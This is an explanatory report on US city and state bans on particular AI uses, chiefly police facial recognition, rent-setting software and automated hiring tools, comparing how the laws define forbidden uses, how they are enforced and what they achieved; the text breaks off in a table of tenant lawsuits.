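# Local bans on specific uses of AI and what they achieved

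## What cities and states have banned

Since 2019, cities and states, most of them in the United States, have passed laws that forbid particular uses of artificial intelligence. The first laws concerned facial recognition by police. Later ones covered software that recommends rents to landlords, tools that rank job applicants, cameras that read licence plates, chatbots that offer therapy and, in 2026, shop prices adjusted to each customer. Legislators restricted these uses but not the technology itself. For example, a San Francisco police officer may not run a suspect's photograph through a face-matching program, but a company in the city may write and sell one. Although the laws are mostly local and often untidy, they offer practical evidence for a newer debate over whether governments should prohibit certain capabilities of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models outright.

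### How the technologies work, and what legislators feared

A facial recognition search starts with a photograph of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings for faces in a database, and returns a list of possible matches ranked by similarity. The National League of Cities' *Facial Recognition Guide for Cities* (2021) divides such a system into a source of images, the matching software and a database, and a police force need not own all three. MacMillan (2024) explained in a *Washington Post* investigation that databases can hold millions of pictures and that a search can return dozens of candidates. A detective then picks one person or nobody, so much depends on the quality of the photograph and the detective's judgement. Live facial recognition instead checks the faces of people passing a camera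 against a watchlist.

Legislators feared wrongful arrests above all. ASIS International's *Municipalities Frown at Facial Recognition Over Privacy, Justice Concerns* describes the best-known case. Detroit police were looking for a man who had stolen about $3,800 of goods from a shop, and facial recognition software matched the shop's footage to Robert Williams. A security officer who had watched the same footage then picked Williams from a photo line-up. Police held him for 30 hours before he made bail, and prosecutors later dropped the case. By MacMillan's count, the technology had contributed to the wrongful arrests of at least seven Americans by May 2024, six of them Black. The count is based on lawsuits, so it leaves out anyone who never sued. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found more false matches for Asian and Black faces than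 for white ones. In database searches, Black women had the most false matches.

A second fear was tracking, which better software makes worse. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission, told Fortune (2019) of a worry that the technology would "get too good and be the perfect form of surveillance". A council concerned about errors can wait for better software or require a test, but neither would prevent tracking by software that works.

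Rent-setting software, which its sellers call revenue management software, tells landlords what to charge. One well-known example, RealPage's YieldStar, recommends rent increases based on data that landlords share, according to Route Fifty's *Cities lead bans on algorithmic rent hikes as states lag behind* (2025). The dispute is over the use of nonpublic competitor data, meaning the rents, occupancy and lease terms that landlords give the software company. Legislators feared that landlords could fix prices by subscribing to the same program, with the same result as if they had broken antitrust law by phoning one another. James Solomon, a Jersey City councilmember, told Governing that algorithms are not bad in themselves but that this one "magnifies" the harm landlords do by sharing private data. Landlords and software companies facing antitrust suits deny wrongdoing and say the software benefits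 the housing market, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

An employer with several hundred applications for one job uses an automated hiring tool to score each of them, perhaps against the job description or the records of past employees who did well, and a recruiter reads the ones with the highest scores. New York City's legal term for software that scores, classifies or ranks people for hiring or promotion is "automated employment decision tool". The fear was that these tools would discriminate without anyone intending or noticing it. A program that learns from a firm's past choices can learn the firm's preferences, and rejected applicants have no way of knowing why they were turned down. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers found that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

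### From San Francisco to the rent laws

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted on 14 May 2019 to stop city departments from using facial recognition. The San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a department to obtain, retain, access or use it. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland followed that summer. Many of the bans date from the months after the protests over the police killing of George Floyd in May 2020. Austin passed its ban that June, in a resolution that also restricted tear gas and chokeholds. Boston, Pittsburgh and Jackson, Mississippi, acted in the same year. In December, Madison, Wisconsin, voted 17 to 2 for a ban that still let its police use the technology in human trafficking cases (The Daily Cardinal, *Madison City Council passes ban on facial recognition technology*, 2020).

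Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with facial recognition bans by the end of 2020, five more municipalities in 2021, and none in 2022 or 2023. In 2024, the Security Industry Association, a trade group that lobbies against blanket bans, gave the *Washington Post* a total of 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont. The two totals differ slightly, and there is no official register to check them against. The association's *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) lists 13 states and 23 localities, but it includes laws that only set conditions on use.

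Portland, Oregon, went further than earlier cities by extending its ban on facial recognition to businesses. On 9 September 2020 its council unanimously passed two ordinances. The first stopped city bureaus from buying or using the technology, although an assistant police chief had told a public session that January that the force neither used it nor was seeking it. The second, in effect since 1 January 2021, bans private entities from using it in "places of public accommodation", a term from the Americans with Disabilities Act. These include shops, restaurants, hotels, theatres, doctors' offices and private schools, but not workplaces such as offices and factories. According to ASIS International, city staff had in mind a petrol station whose door unlocked only for customers who let it scan their faces.

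City of Portland's *Chapter 34.10 Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* has three exceptions. Businesses may use the technology where another law requires it, people may unlock their own phones and computers with their faces, and social media applications may detect faces automatically. Under the chapter's private right of action, an injured person can sue without waiting for a public authority and recover actual damages or $1,000 for each day of violation, whichever is greater. Few places have copied Portland. Baltimore did in 2021, though Lazzarotti, Gavejian and Atrakchi (2021), in *Baltimore Officially Bans Private Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, note that its law left out the city police and ran only until December 2022. In New York City, Madison Square Garden has used face scans to bar lawyers who were suing the venue. Lane (2026), in *Momentum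 builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'*, reported in August that a bill against scanning customers had majority support on the city council. In mid-November the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, was still calling for the council to act.

Bans on rent-setting software spread faster. San Francisco passed the first in August 2024, followed by Philadelphia and Berkeley, then Minneapolis in March 2025. By August 2026, *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws* (2026), a bulletin from Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises property owners, listed 14 local laws. It omits Santa Monica's ban, which PYMNTS reported, so the true number is at least 15. New York and California were the first states to ban the practice, according to an update to Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent-Setting Software* (2025).

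The table sets out the main laws, with a few from smaller groups. Morgan Lewis is the source for the rent laws.

| Use | Place | Passed | Whom it binds | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | San Francisco | 2019 | City departments, including police | In force |
| Facial recognition | Vermont | 2020 | Police statewide | In force, with an exemption for child exploitation cases |
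| Facial recognition | New Orleans | 2020 | City police | Overturned July 2022 |
| Facial recognition | Portland, Oregon | 2020 | Businesses open to the public | In force |
| Facial recognition | Virginia | 2021 | Local police | Replaced in 2022 by rules that allow broad use |
| Facial recognition | Baltimore | 2021 | Residents, businesses and most city departments, but not police | Ended December 2022 |
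| Predictive policing | Santa Cruz, California | 2020 | City police | In force |
| Hiring tools without a bias audit | New York City | 2021 | Employers and employment agencies | In force; enforcement began July 2023 |
| Rent-setting software | San Francisco | 2024 | Landlords | In force |
| Rent-setting software | Twelve other cities and counties, among them Philadelphia and Seattle | 2024–2026 | Chiefly landlords | In force |
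| Rent-setting software | Rockville, Maryland | By 2026 | Landlords | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Chatbot therapy | Illinois | 2025 | Companies and therapists | In force |
| Surveillance pricing | Seattle | 2026 | Businesses | Signed October 2026 |
| Surveillance pricing | New York City | 2026 | Businesses | Council passed it 12 November 2026; unsigned in mid-November |

Predictive policing software uses past police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Critics feared that it would send officers back to the neighbourhoods they had always policed most heavily. Surveillance pricing sets the price a shopper sees using personal data such as location, credit or browsing history. *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* (Kim, 2026) reports that an investigation cited by the council found that the price of a television in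 Target's app varied between $499 and $599 depending on where the shopper was standing. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have laws similar to New York City's, and that legislators are going ahead despite limited public evidence of how widely companies use the practice.

### Ban, condition, pause or cancelled contract

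These measures differ widely, though headlines call nearly all of them bans. A strict ban forbids a use no matter what safeguards the user offers. San Francisco's rule for its departments is a strict ban, because no audit or training would make a search lawful.

A conditional ban forbids a use unless the user meets a stated condition. Under New York City's hiring law, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested, within the past year, whether it selects people of different sexes and racial groups at different rates. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Maryland lets employers use certain facial recognition services in job interviews only if the applicant consents, according to the Montana Legislature's *Other States on Facial Recognition*. Most state laws on police use of facial recognition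 are also conditional. Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* mapped 15 states with limits in 2024, typically a warrant requirement, notice to the defendant or a restriction to serious crimes. Oversight ordinances are a weaker form. Urbana, Illinois, for example, requires council approval before its police acquire new surveillance technology, as WAND-TV's *Urbana City Council passes sweeping surveillance tech regulations* reported in 2026.

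A moratorium is a ban that lasts until a set date or until somebody writes rules. New Bedford, Massachusetts, passed a temporary ordinance in September 2026 that kept its licence plate cameras switched off. Lennon (2026), in *City Council passes temporary ordinance continuing Flock shutdown*, quotes one councillor who did not want a permanent ban and hoped for "tangible" regulation within months. Some moratoriums are not laws, and a police chief who declares one can end it. Milwaukee's police department announced a voluntary pause on facial recognition in February 2026 as the city's oversight bodies prepared to step in, according to Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*.

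Cancelling a contract is an even weaker prohibition, because it removes one company's product without forbidding anything. Pflugerville, Texas, dropped the camera company Flock in 2026 and only later passed rules on surveillance and data sharing (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*). In October 2026, Tempe, Arizona, banned automated licence plate readers, which are camera systems that read and store the number plates of passing vehicles. It was the first city in the state to do so, according to De Young (2026, *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras*).

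### Why cities went first

Congress considered bills on facial recognition but did not pass them. A Senate bill on companies' collection of facial data was stuck in committee when San Francisco voted on its ban, according to MuckRock's *With federal facial recognition regulation stalled, local legislators start to step in*. A 2020 bill would have halted federal use and required states and cities to adopt their own moratoriums to receive some grants. One of its sponsors, Representative Pramila Jayapal, said that Congress is slow and that change on such issues often starts in cities and states.

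State legislatures were also slow to pass bans. Bills to ban or severely restrict facial recognition failed in at least 17 states in 2020 and 2021, according to the Security Industry Association's *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021). Nearly all of the bills covered only government use. The association has a stake in the issue, but its account of the hearings is informative. State police, prosecutors and labour departments testified about cases they would lose, and a Colorado committee voted 12 to 0 against one bill. A city council faces fewer such witnesses, and it may be banning technology its police do not yet have, as Portland's was.

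Federal authorities had already brought antitrust suits over rents against RealPage and large landlords. Those cases are slow, and plaintiffs have to prove an unlawful agreement. An ordinance that forbids rent-setting software may make liability easier to prove, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis, and it lets tenants sue for themselves. These are good reasons for a city to legislate even while a federal case is pending.

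### What a city controls

A city council has the most power over its own departments. It can forbid its police to buy a tool, use it, or accept results that someone else obtained with it, and Austin's resolution attempts all three. The state can still take this power away. Milwaukee's Fire and Police Commission lost its authority over police policy through a revenue-sharing agreement between the city and the state, according to WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026).

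A city has only as much authority over businesses as its state gives it. Portland's ordinance and the rent laws depend on that authority, and a state or Congress can preempt (override) them.

A city has almost no power over outside agencies. Portland's code exempts the federal government, the State of Oregon and every other city and county, and San Francisco exempts federally regulated facilities at its own airport and port. In 2019 the FBI could search more than 640 million photographs, many of them from state driving licence records, and city bans did not restrict those searches. In Pittsburgh, according to MacMillan, council member Ricky Burgess told colleagues in 2020 that the city already relied on the state's facial recognition system, which the council could not control, and called their bill "window dressing". The police department denies using the technology.

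A ban can also affect police outside the state or city that passed it. Police around Washington, D.C., had used a regional system more than 14,000 times since 2017, and its computers were in northern Virginia. When Virginia's ban took effect in July 2021, police in Maryland and the capital stood to lose the system too, according to the Security Industry Association.

### The working parts of a ban

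Five things decide what a ban achieves. The first is how the text defines the acts it forbids. Portland's code defines face recognition as a search of one face against many, so it is unclear whether the ban covers a system that compares one face with one stored photograph. The second is enforcement, which requires someone to discover a violation and the violator to face a penalty. A Portland shopper can claim $1,000 a day, but only after learning that the shop's camera was matching faces.

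Burgess was warning about displacement, in which the banned activity continues through another party, in another place or with another tool. Survival is whether the law outlasts the mood that produced it; New Orleans kept its ban for about a year and a half. Effect, the hardest to measure, is whether the harm declined. In some cities there is little effect to find. Portland's police were not running searches before 2020, so the ordinance banning them cannot have reduced wrongful arrests there, though it may have prevented some later ones.

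## How the laws define the forbidden use

A ban has to specify a technology and the acts it forbids, and a few words in either part can change which uses are banned. Suppose a city department wants software that guesses from visitors' faces whether they are angry. San Francisco's facial recognition ban would not apply, because the San Francisco Administrative Code defines the technology as a process that helps in "identifying or verifying an individual", and this software does not identify anyone. Boston's ban would apply, because its definition also covers "capturing information about an individual" from the features of a face, according to the text in Boston City Council's *Report of Committee Chair* (2020).

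Oakland's definition is even broader and includes software that uses the face, head or body to infer emotions, associations or location. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns for facial recognition bans, compared 17 local bans three years after San Francisco's and recommended broad definitions like these. One reason is that software can follow a person through a building, or gather every picture of the same person, without identifying them by name.

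A broad definition of the forbidden use may need exceptions. City staff use software to find and blur faces in police video before releasing it, and a law against capturing information from faces might forbid that. King County, Washington, therefore allows face detection for redacting a recording, as long as the software keeps no facial recognition data. Boston allows redaction software only if it is incapable of face surveillance.

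Portland, Oregon's ban on private use of face recognition leaves unclear whether one-to-one comparison is forbidden, because the city wrote the ban in terms of searches of one face against many. For example, a gym might have a member swipe a card, then use a camera to compare the member's face with the one photograph on file. This involves no search of many faces, so the ban seems to allow it. But the code makes an exception for people unlocking their own phones, which is also a one-to-one comparison. The exception would be unnecessary if the ban covered only searches, so a court would have to decide which reading is right.

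### Owning, using and receiving results

A ban that covers only the software may change little, because police can get a name from another agency's system. EFF points out that many local forces have no system of their own and turn to state agencies, regional intelligence centres or the FBI.

Northampton, Massachusetts, has one of the more narrowly worded bans. Its code bars officials from spending city resources to obtain, keep, access or use a face surveillance system (eCode360, 2019). An officer who emails a photograph to a state agency and gets a name back could argue that the agency, not the city, used the system.

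San Francisco's code also forbids departments to obtain or use "any information obtained from" the technology, but awkward drafting makes it unclear whether this covers results from other agencies. Read literally, the ban does not cover a result from another agency's computer, because it refers to facial recognition on software or devices that the city issued. But the next clause excuses a department that receives results unintentionally, provided that the department did not ask for them and logs them in its annual surveillance report. That clause would have little purpose if results from outside were lawful anyway.

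The exception for unrequested results has already mattered. EFF describes a case in which San Francisco police sent other agencies a bulletin with a photograph of an unknown suspect. One agency ran the photograph through facial recognition, and San Francisco police used the results.

Boston's council dealt more directly with officials asking others to run searches. The first draft of its ordinance would have let police use evidence from a face surveillance system to investigate a specific crime, no matter who had asked for the search. In June 2020 the committee added the condition that the evidence not be "generated by or at the request of" the city or its officials. The ordinance also forbids agreements with third parties to use such systems on the city's behalf, and it counts contractors and vendors as city officials.

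Berkeley forbids officials even to request the technology or its results. Berkeley City Council (2019) considered a committee amendment to exempt evidence in a specific case if nobody had "intentionally solicited" it. According to EFF, the city must log any results it receives by accident and must generally destroy them. Before New Orleans dropped its ban, it forbade the use of information generated with a city official's knowledge. EFF opposes any exemption for outside evidence, arguing that it invites gamesmanship, and found no such exemption in 12 of the 17 places.

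### Phones, bundled features and other exemptions

Many ordinary products, such as phones that unlock when their owner looks at them, now include facial recognition, which is a problem for a law that forbids owning it. San Francisco's supervisors addressed this problem seven months after their first vote. San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019) lets a department have a product with facial recognition if the manufacturer installed the feature as standard, the department cannot delete it, and the product's other functions are essential to the city's work. Before buying, the department must find in writing that it does not want the product for that feature and cannot get a version without it. It must also certify each year that it complies.

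San Francisco's exception lets city departments have devices with face recognition but not use the feature. Boston and Portland go further and let staff unlock their work devices by face. Before San Francisco amended its law, finding the software on a city computer would have been enough to show a violation. Now an outsider has to show that a department used it.

Boston's police raised the same problem about BriefCam, a video analysis program. They told the committee that their licence let them switch off facial recognition and keep the features that recognise objects and summarise long recordings. They found the draft vague and wanted language that plainly allowed this. The final text has no such exemption. It forbids possessing software that "performs face surveillance", but leaves unclear whether this covers a program whose facial recognition is switched off.

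Boston's ordinance lets officials comply with the National Child Search Assistance Act, a federal law on reporting missing children. EFF thinks this exemption is unnecessary, because the act only requires agencies to report information they already have, and 13 of the 17 places have no such exemption. San Francisco's ban is subject to a clause protecting the legal powers of the district attorney, the sheriff and the chief probation officers. Portland, Maine, allows face-recognition locks on restricted city buildings for people who have agreed to them.

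Portland, Oregon's rule for city bureaus has fewer gaps than its rule for businesses. The Tenth Amendment Center, an advocacy group that favours state and local limits on federal power, quotes the bureau rule as forbidding bureaus to "acquire, evaluate or use" facial recognition, so even a trial is unlawful. Bureaus also may not direct others to use it for them. Digital Watch's *Portland city (USA) introduces restrictions on facial recognition technology* lists the exemptions as unlocking staff devices, face detection in social media and redaction.

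### How a rule narrowed New York City's hiring law

New York City's hiring law defines the software it covers in two layers, and the second is much narrower than the first. The first layer, the statute, covers software based on machine learning or similar methods whose output employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". On an ordinary reading, a recruiter who looks at a software score beside each résumé is getting substantial assistance.

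The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then wrote a rule to explain the phrase, and revised it after public hearings. CIO Dive reported that, under the final version, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

If an employer bases a hiring decision 40% on a résumé score, 35% on an interview and 25% on a written test, it needs a bias audit because the score counts more than any other factor. If it changes the weights to 30%, 40% and 30%, it needs no audit, although the scoring software is the same and may still prevent many people from getting the job. The law still covers a program that rejects applicants on score alone.

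The rule also covers only programs in which the computer itself helps to choose the inputs, or the weight each one gets, to improve accuracy. A program that awards points for keywords chosen by a recruiter would probably not be covered, even if the keywords favour one sex. Applicants cannot see how the inputs and weights are chosen, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

The rule also requires the auditor to compare selection rates by sex, by race, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. A group's "impact ratio" is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The auditor may exclude a group from these ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify the exclusion and report the group's numbers. With 5,000 applicants, the auditor could exclude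 a group of 99 people.

### One rent tool in three versions

Three versions of a program that recommends a rent for a two-bedroom flat might show the landlord the same screen, but how rent laws treat them varies from place to place. Version (a) calculates the figure from private leases that competing landlords have pooled, version (b) from public listings only, and version (c) from the landlord's own records only.

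| Law | (a) Pooled private leases | (b) Public listings | (c) Landlord's own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Forbidden | Allowed | Probably allowed, though the definition is loose |
| New York State | Forbidden | Forbidden if the data come from two or more separate owners or managers | Allowed |
| Portland, Oregon | Forbidden | Allowed, unless the tool otherwise enables landlords to coordinate | Allowed |

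San Francisco's ordinance bans the sale and use of an "algorithmic device", which the City of San Francisco's *Use and Sale of Algorithmic Devices Prohibited* defines as software that performs calculations on nonpublic competitor data to advise a landlord on rents or on leaving a unit vacant. The definition covers anonymised data too. Software that uses public data instead is lawful, and the San Francisco Board of Supervisors wrote in the findings of *Ban on Automated Rent-Setting* (2024) that it did not intend to prevent such software. The ordinance also allows reports that publish existing rents in aggregate without recommending future ones.

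Version (c) is unclear because the definition of nonpublic competitor data covers any information unavailable to the general public, including actual rents and lease dates, "regardless whether" it comes from a competitor. Read literally, the definition includes a landlord's own leases. A court would probably not read it that way, since the findings are about landlords who coordinate by sharing data. The City of San Francisco's public guide, *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco* (2024), repeats the loose definition but adds that general property management software remains legal.

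New York State defines the forbidden use by what the software does. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025) says that software performs a forbidden "coordinating function" if it collects prices, supply levels or lease dates from two or more owners or managers, processes them, and recommends rents or other terms. This applies whether or not the information is secret, so version (b) is unlawful in New York if its listings come from separate owners. The law firm Foley & Lardner notes that federal courts, by contrast, have generally treated pricing software that uses public information as less of a problem.

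The state law does not require plaintiffs to prove that competitors agreed with one another, because it treats a landlord's own use of the software as an unlawful agreement. A landlord must have acted knowingly or with "reckless disregard", so failing to ask how the software works is a poor defence. The law also covers anyone who uses a recommendation to "set or adjust" a rent. Foley & Lardner reads this to mean that a landlord who starts from the recommended figure and then changes it might still be liable. One of the law's sponsors told the State Assembly that it might apply to small landlords who ask ChatGPT to analyse rents on the internet. After RealPage sued, a federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of part of the law, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

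Portland, Oregon, adopted a rent law that falls between the other two. City of Portland's *Prohibited Anti-Competitive Rental Practices* (2026) forbids "price fixing" by any system or process, whether or not it is called an algorithm, that uses information about homes with different owners. It exempts public data, appraisals and market research, and it fully exempts landlords with five or fewer homes.

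Version (c) is harder to classify when the landlord hires a management company that runs buildings for several owners. Portland does not treat the company's combined records as its own, because the homes have different owners, so using software to set rents from those private leases is illegal. New York's definition requires at least two owners or managers who do not share a manager, so the same pooling appears to be lawful there. A company that manages a thousand homes might get much of the benefit of version (a) this way.

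The definitions also differ in which software recommendations they cover. San Francisco's covers rents and occupancy. Santa Monica's ordinance uses much of the same language but adds "rates for non-rent fees" (eCode360, 2025), so a company cannot avoid it by recommending higher fees instead of higher rent.

### The RealPage settlement

Under San Francisco's wording, a software company can keep selling there if it removes the nonpublic competitor data. Lawsuits alone had not brought about that change everywhere. In April 2025, San Diego justified its own proposed ban partly on the grounds that RealPage was still offering its software to local landlords despite the federal antitrust case (City of San Diego, 2025).

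On 24 November 2025, the federal government proposed to settle that case on terms that would apply to RealPage's software nationwide once a court approved them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires RealPage to End the Sharing of Competitively Sensitive Information*. RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing, according to San Mateo Daily Journal's *New limits for a rent algorithm*. A monitor would watch the company for three years. Gail Slater, the head of the department's antitrust division, defended the deal on X, calling it "as good as any relief we would get", according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025).

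The settlement terms distinguish between training a pricing program and operating it. In training, the program learns from past leases how rents respond to factors such as the season and the number of empty flats. In operation, it uses current information to recommend a rent. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' nonpublic data "in runtime operation", according to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software* reports that the company could still train its models on some of that data if it was at least a year old.

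Real Estate News (2025) lists further terms. RealPage could not use geographic models narrower than a state, which would make it harder for old leases from one neighbourhood to shape recommendations there. It would also have to stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and remove or redesign features that limit price decreases.

A program that satisfies the settlement could still break a local or state law, so landlords with homes in several states cannot treat the settlement as permission. New York's law covers "historical" prices, however old they are, and using them to train an algorithm. Portland's also mentions model training. San Francisco's does not, but learning from private leases is arguably a calculation on nonpublic data, and the law's definition has no time limit either.

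By San Francisco's findings, removing the nonpublic data would count as a success for the ban, because the supervisors wrote that they were aiming only at software that analyses and shares such data. Anyone who thinks the harm comes from many landlords taking advice from one program will be less satisfied, because the advice can continue. A program that runs entirely on public listings could also discourage landlords from cutting rents. San Francisco's ordinance would not forbid such a feature, and the settlement restricts it only for RealPage.

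### Narrow and broad wording

Terziev and Gulker (2026), in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws*, argue for narrow rules because the effect on consumers depends on the data an algorithm uses and the goals of the software. They wrote the paper for the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours free markets. They also write that vague, fragmented laws leave companies and users unsure what will bring a penalty. The complaint about fragmentation is fair, since Shelterforce reported in July 2025 that legislators in at least 30 cities and states had proposed laws on rent software within several months. Vagueness is a weaker objection to a text like San Francisco's, which already depends on the kind of data the software uses.

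Albertson, Ensign and colleagues, in *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, suggest that the settlement may show other companies what acceptable pricing software looks like. If so, one case could influence a whole industry without a new law. But other sellers would be following it by choice, and the settlement's monitor has a short term. A statute binds every seller and lasts until someone repeals it or a court strikes it down. McQuade (2025), in a note for the Iowa Law Review, argues that legislation is needed whatever the courts decide, because RealPage's scheme does not fit neatly into existing federal antitrust analysis. McQuade also wants legislators to target the scheme's critical features and spare useful technology.

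Supporters of broad wording doubt that laws should distinguish between private and public data. The American Economic Liberties Project's *A New Culprit in the Housing Crisis* (2024) describes software that bases its recommendations on proprietary data or on public data sets, and treats both as part of the same problem. The group later praised New York's law. Landlords post asking rents online, and a program that collects them every day could let each landlord track the others' rents closely without any private lease data. A law that names one type of data also has to be amended when software sellers find another type that works as well.

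An early draft of Portland's ordinance against anti-competitive rental practices listed "spreadsheets" alongside artificial intelligence. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group sceptical of the measure, objected that an owner could break the law by looking up similar flats on the listings site RentCafe and working out a rent in Excel. In April 2025 the council voted 12 to 0 to widen the definition of public data and sent the ordinance back to committee. The history in City of Portland's *Amend Affordable Housing Code to add prohibition of anti-competitive rental practices* shows that members replaced the text in October and voted 10 to 1 in November to add an exemption for small landlords. The ordinance passed by 8 votes to 2.

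The final version of Portland's law no longer mentions spreadsheets, and it counts recommendations from public websites as public data even if users have to register or pay. Landlords also have a defence if they can show by clear and convincing evidence that they could not reasonably have known their software was fixing prices. Most harmless uses are therefore protected. However, the exemption for public data does not apply to a tool that is "otherwise enabling coordinated decision-making". If most of Portland's large landlords subscribed to one program that used only public listings and gave them all similar advice, a judge would have to decide whether that was coordination.

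## Who detects violations and who pays

A judge will rule on such questions only if somebody notices the software and brings a case. Violations are hard to notice when the forbidden act is a calculation on someone else's computer. Job applicants can't see the score behind a rejection, and tenants can't see the data behind their new rent. Legislators therefore had to choose who should look for violations. New York City assigned enforcement of its hiring law to a city agency that waits for complaints. Most bans on rent-setting software let tenants sue, while bans on police use of facial recognition leave most of the checking to the councils that passed them.

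### Complaints about hiring tools

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the hiring law. The law has no private right of action, so a rejected applicant who suspects a violation can only complain to the city. To suspect one, the applicant would have to know that software scored the application and that the employer relied on the score heavily enough for the law to apply.

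*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, tested how much an applicant could find out. The researchers drew a random sample of 391 employers, mostly from firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates. From 24 October to 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, 155 students looked for each employer's published bias audit and its notice to candidates. They searched as a job seeker might, spending no more than 30 minutes per employer on its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

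The study found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, but only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no hiring software, or may have decided that its recruiters' judgement outweighs the score, which takes the tool outside the law. It may have sent its notices by email, which the students could not see because they did not apply for jobs. Or it may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, which would be a violation. The researchers could not tell these cases apart from outside, a situation they call "null compliance". They could count the employers that showed they were complying, but could not say how many of the others should have done so. Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law did not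 apply to them.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, meaning a group was selected less than 80% as often as the most selected one. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio that low suggests possible discrimination. The audits left out 20% of ratios because the groups were too small, which the city's rule allows, and most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

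The tools may treat groups fairly, or employers with bad results may not have published them. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In interviews for a companion study, auditors of hiring tools said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups before the students began searching, though the researchers could not establish why.

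Employers have a reason to keep a bad audit private. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool that selects half as many women as men complies with it once the employer publishes the figures. But a rejected applicant or a federal agency could use those figures in a discrimination case. An employer's lawyer might reasonably decide that a possible city fine is a smaller risk than giving evidence to a plaintiff.

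The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, later examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called 311, the city's information and complaints line, to report problems with hiring tools. Of these test calls, 75% never reached the department, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department had received very few complaints, but if most complaints never reach it, their number is a poor measure of how many employers obey the law.

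The auditors also rechecked 32 companies that department staff had reviewed. The staff had identified one violation, while the auditors identified at least 17 possible violations, which concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data they used and how employers published the results. The staff had not used the department's formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which could have advised them. Because the 17 violations are only possible ones and several may involve the same company, they do not show how many of the 32 companies broke the law.

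The choice of companies is a bigger limitation. All 32 had published a bias audit, and the department took their names from lists compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. An employer that used a hiring tool but published nothing would not have been on either list, so the department was only checking the paperwork of employers that had at least tried to comply.

In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. *Null Compliance* describes the department as lacking the power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows such investigations and that the department rarely conducts them. The department's explanation that its resources are limited fits the Comptroller's reading better.

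The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and ask employers for interviews and demonstrations of their tools. DLA Piper told employers in January 2026 to expect more investigations. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the department declined to look for violations without a complaint, to study why so few people complain, or to investigate all the possible violations the auditors found. The promised changes should help applicants who already suspect a violation, but they do little about employers that publish nothing.

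The Cornell researchers refer to employers that say they stopped using the tools because of the law. They describe only one, a company that said it used the tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. If others did the same without saying so, the law had a larger effect than the 18 audits suggest. It is unclear whether applicants gained, because no law makes employers test whether their human recruiters discriminate.

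### Tenants' lawsuits over rent software

Tenants filed lawsuits under the new rent laws in July and August 2026. The table lists them with a case that the city of Providence, Rhode Island, brought in May. Morgan Lewis is the source for the cases and penalties.

| City | Case | Ban took effect | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Gomez v. Greystar | October 2024 | Up to $1,000 per violation |
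| Philadelphia | Liu v. Willow Bridge and RealPage; Jahanbakhsh v. Greystar | February 2025 | $2,000 per violation, or three times the tenant's loss |
| Providence | City of Providence v. Audubon Capital Partners | May 2025 | Up to $500 per violation per day |
| San Diego | Keller v. UDR | June 2025 | Up to $1,000 per violation |
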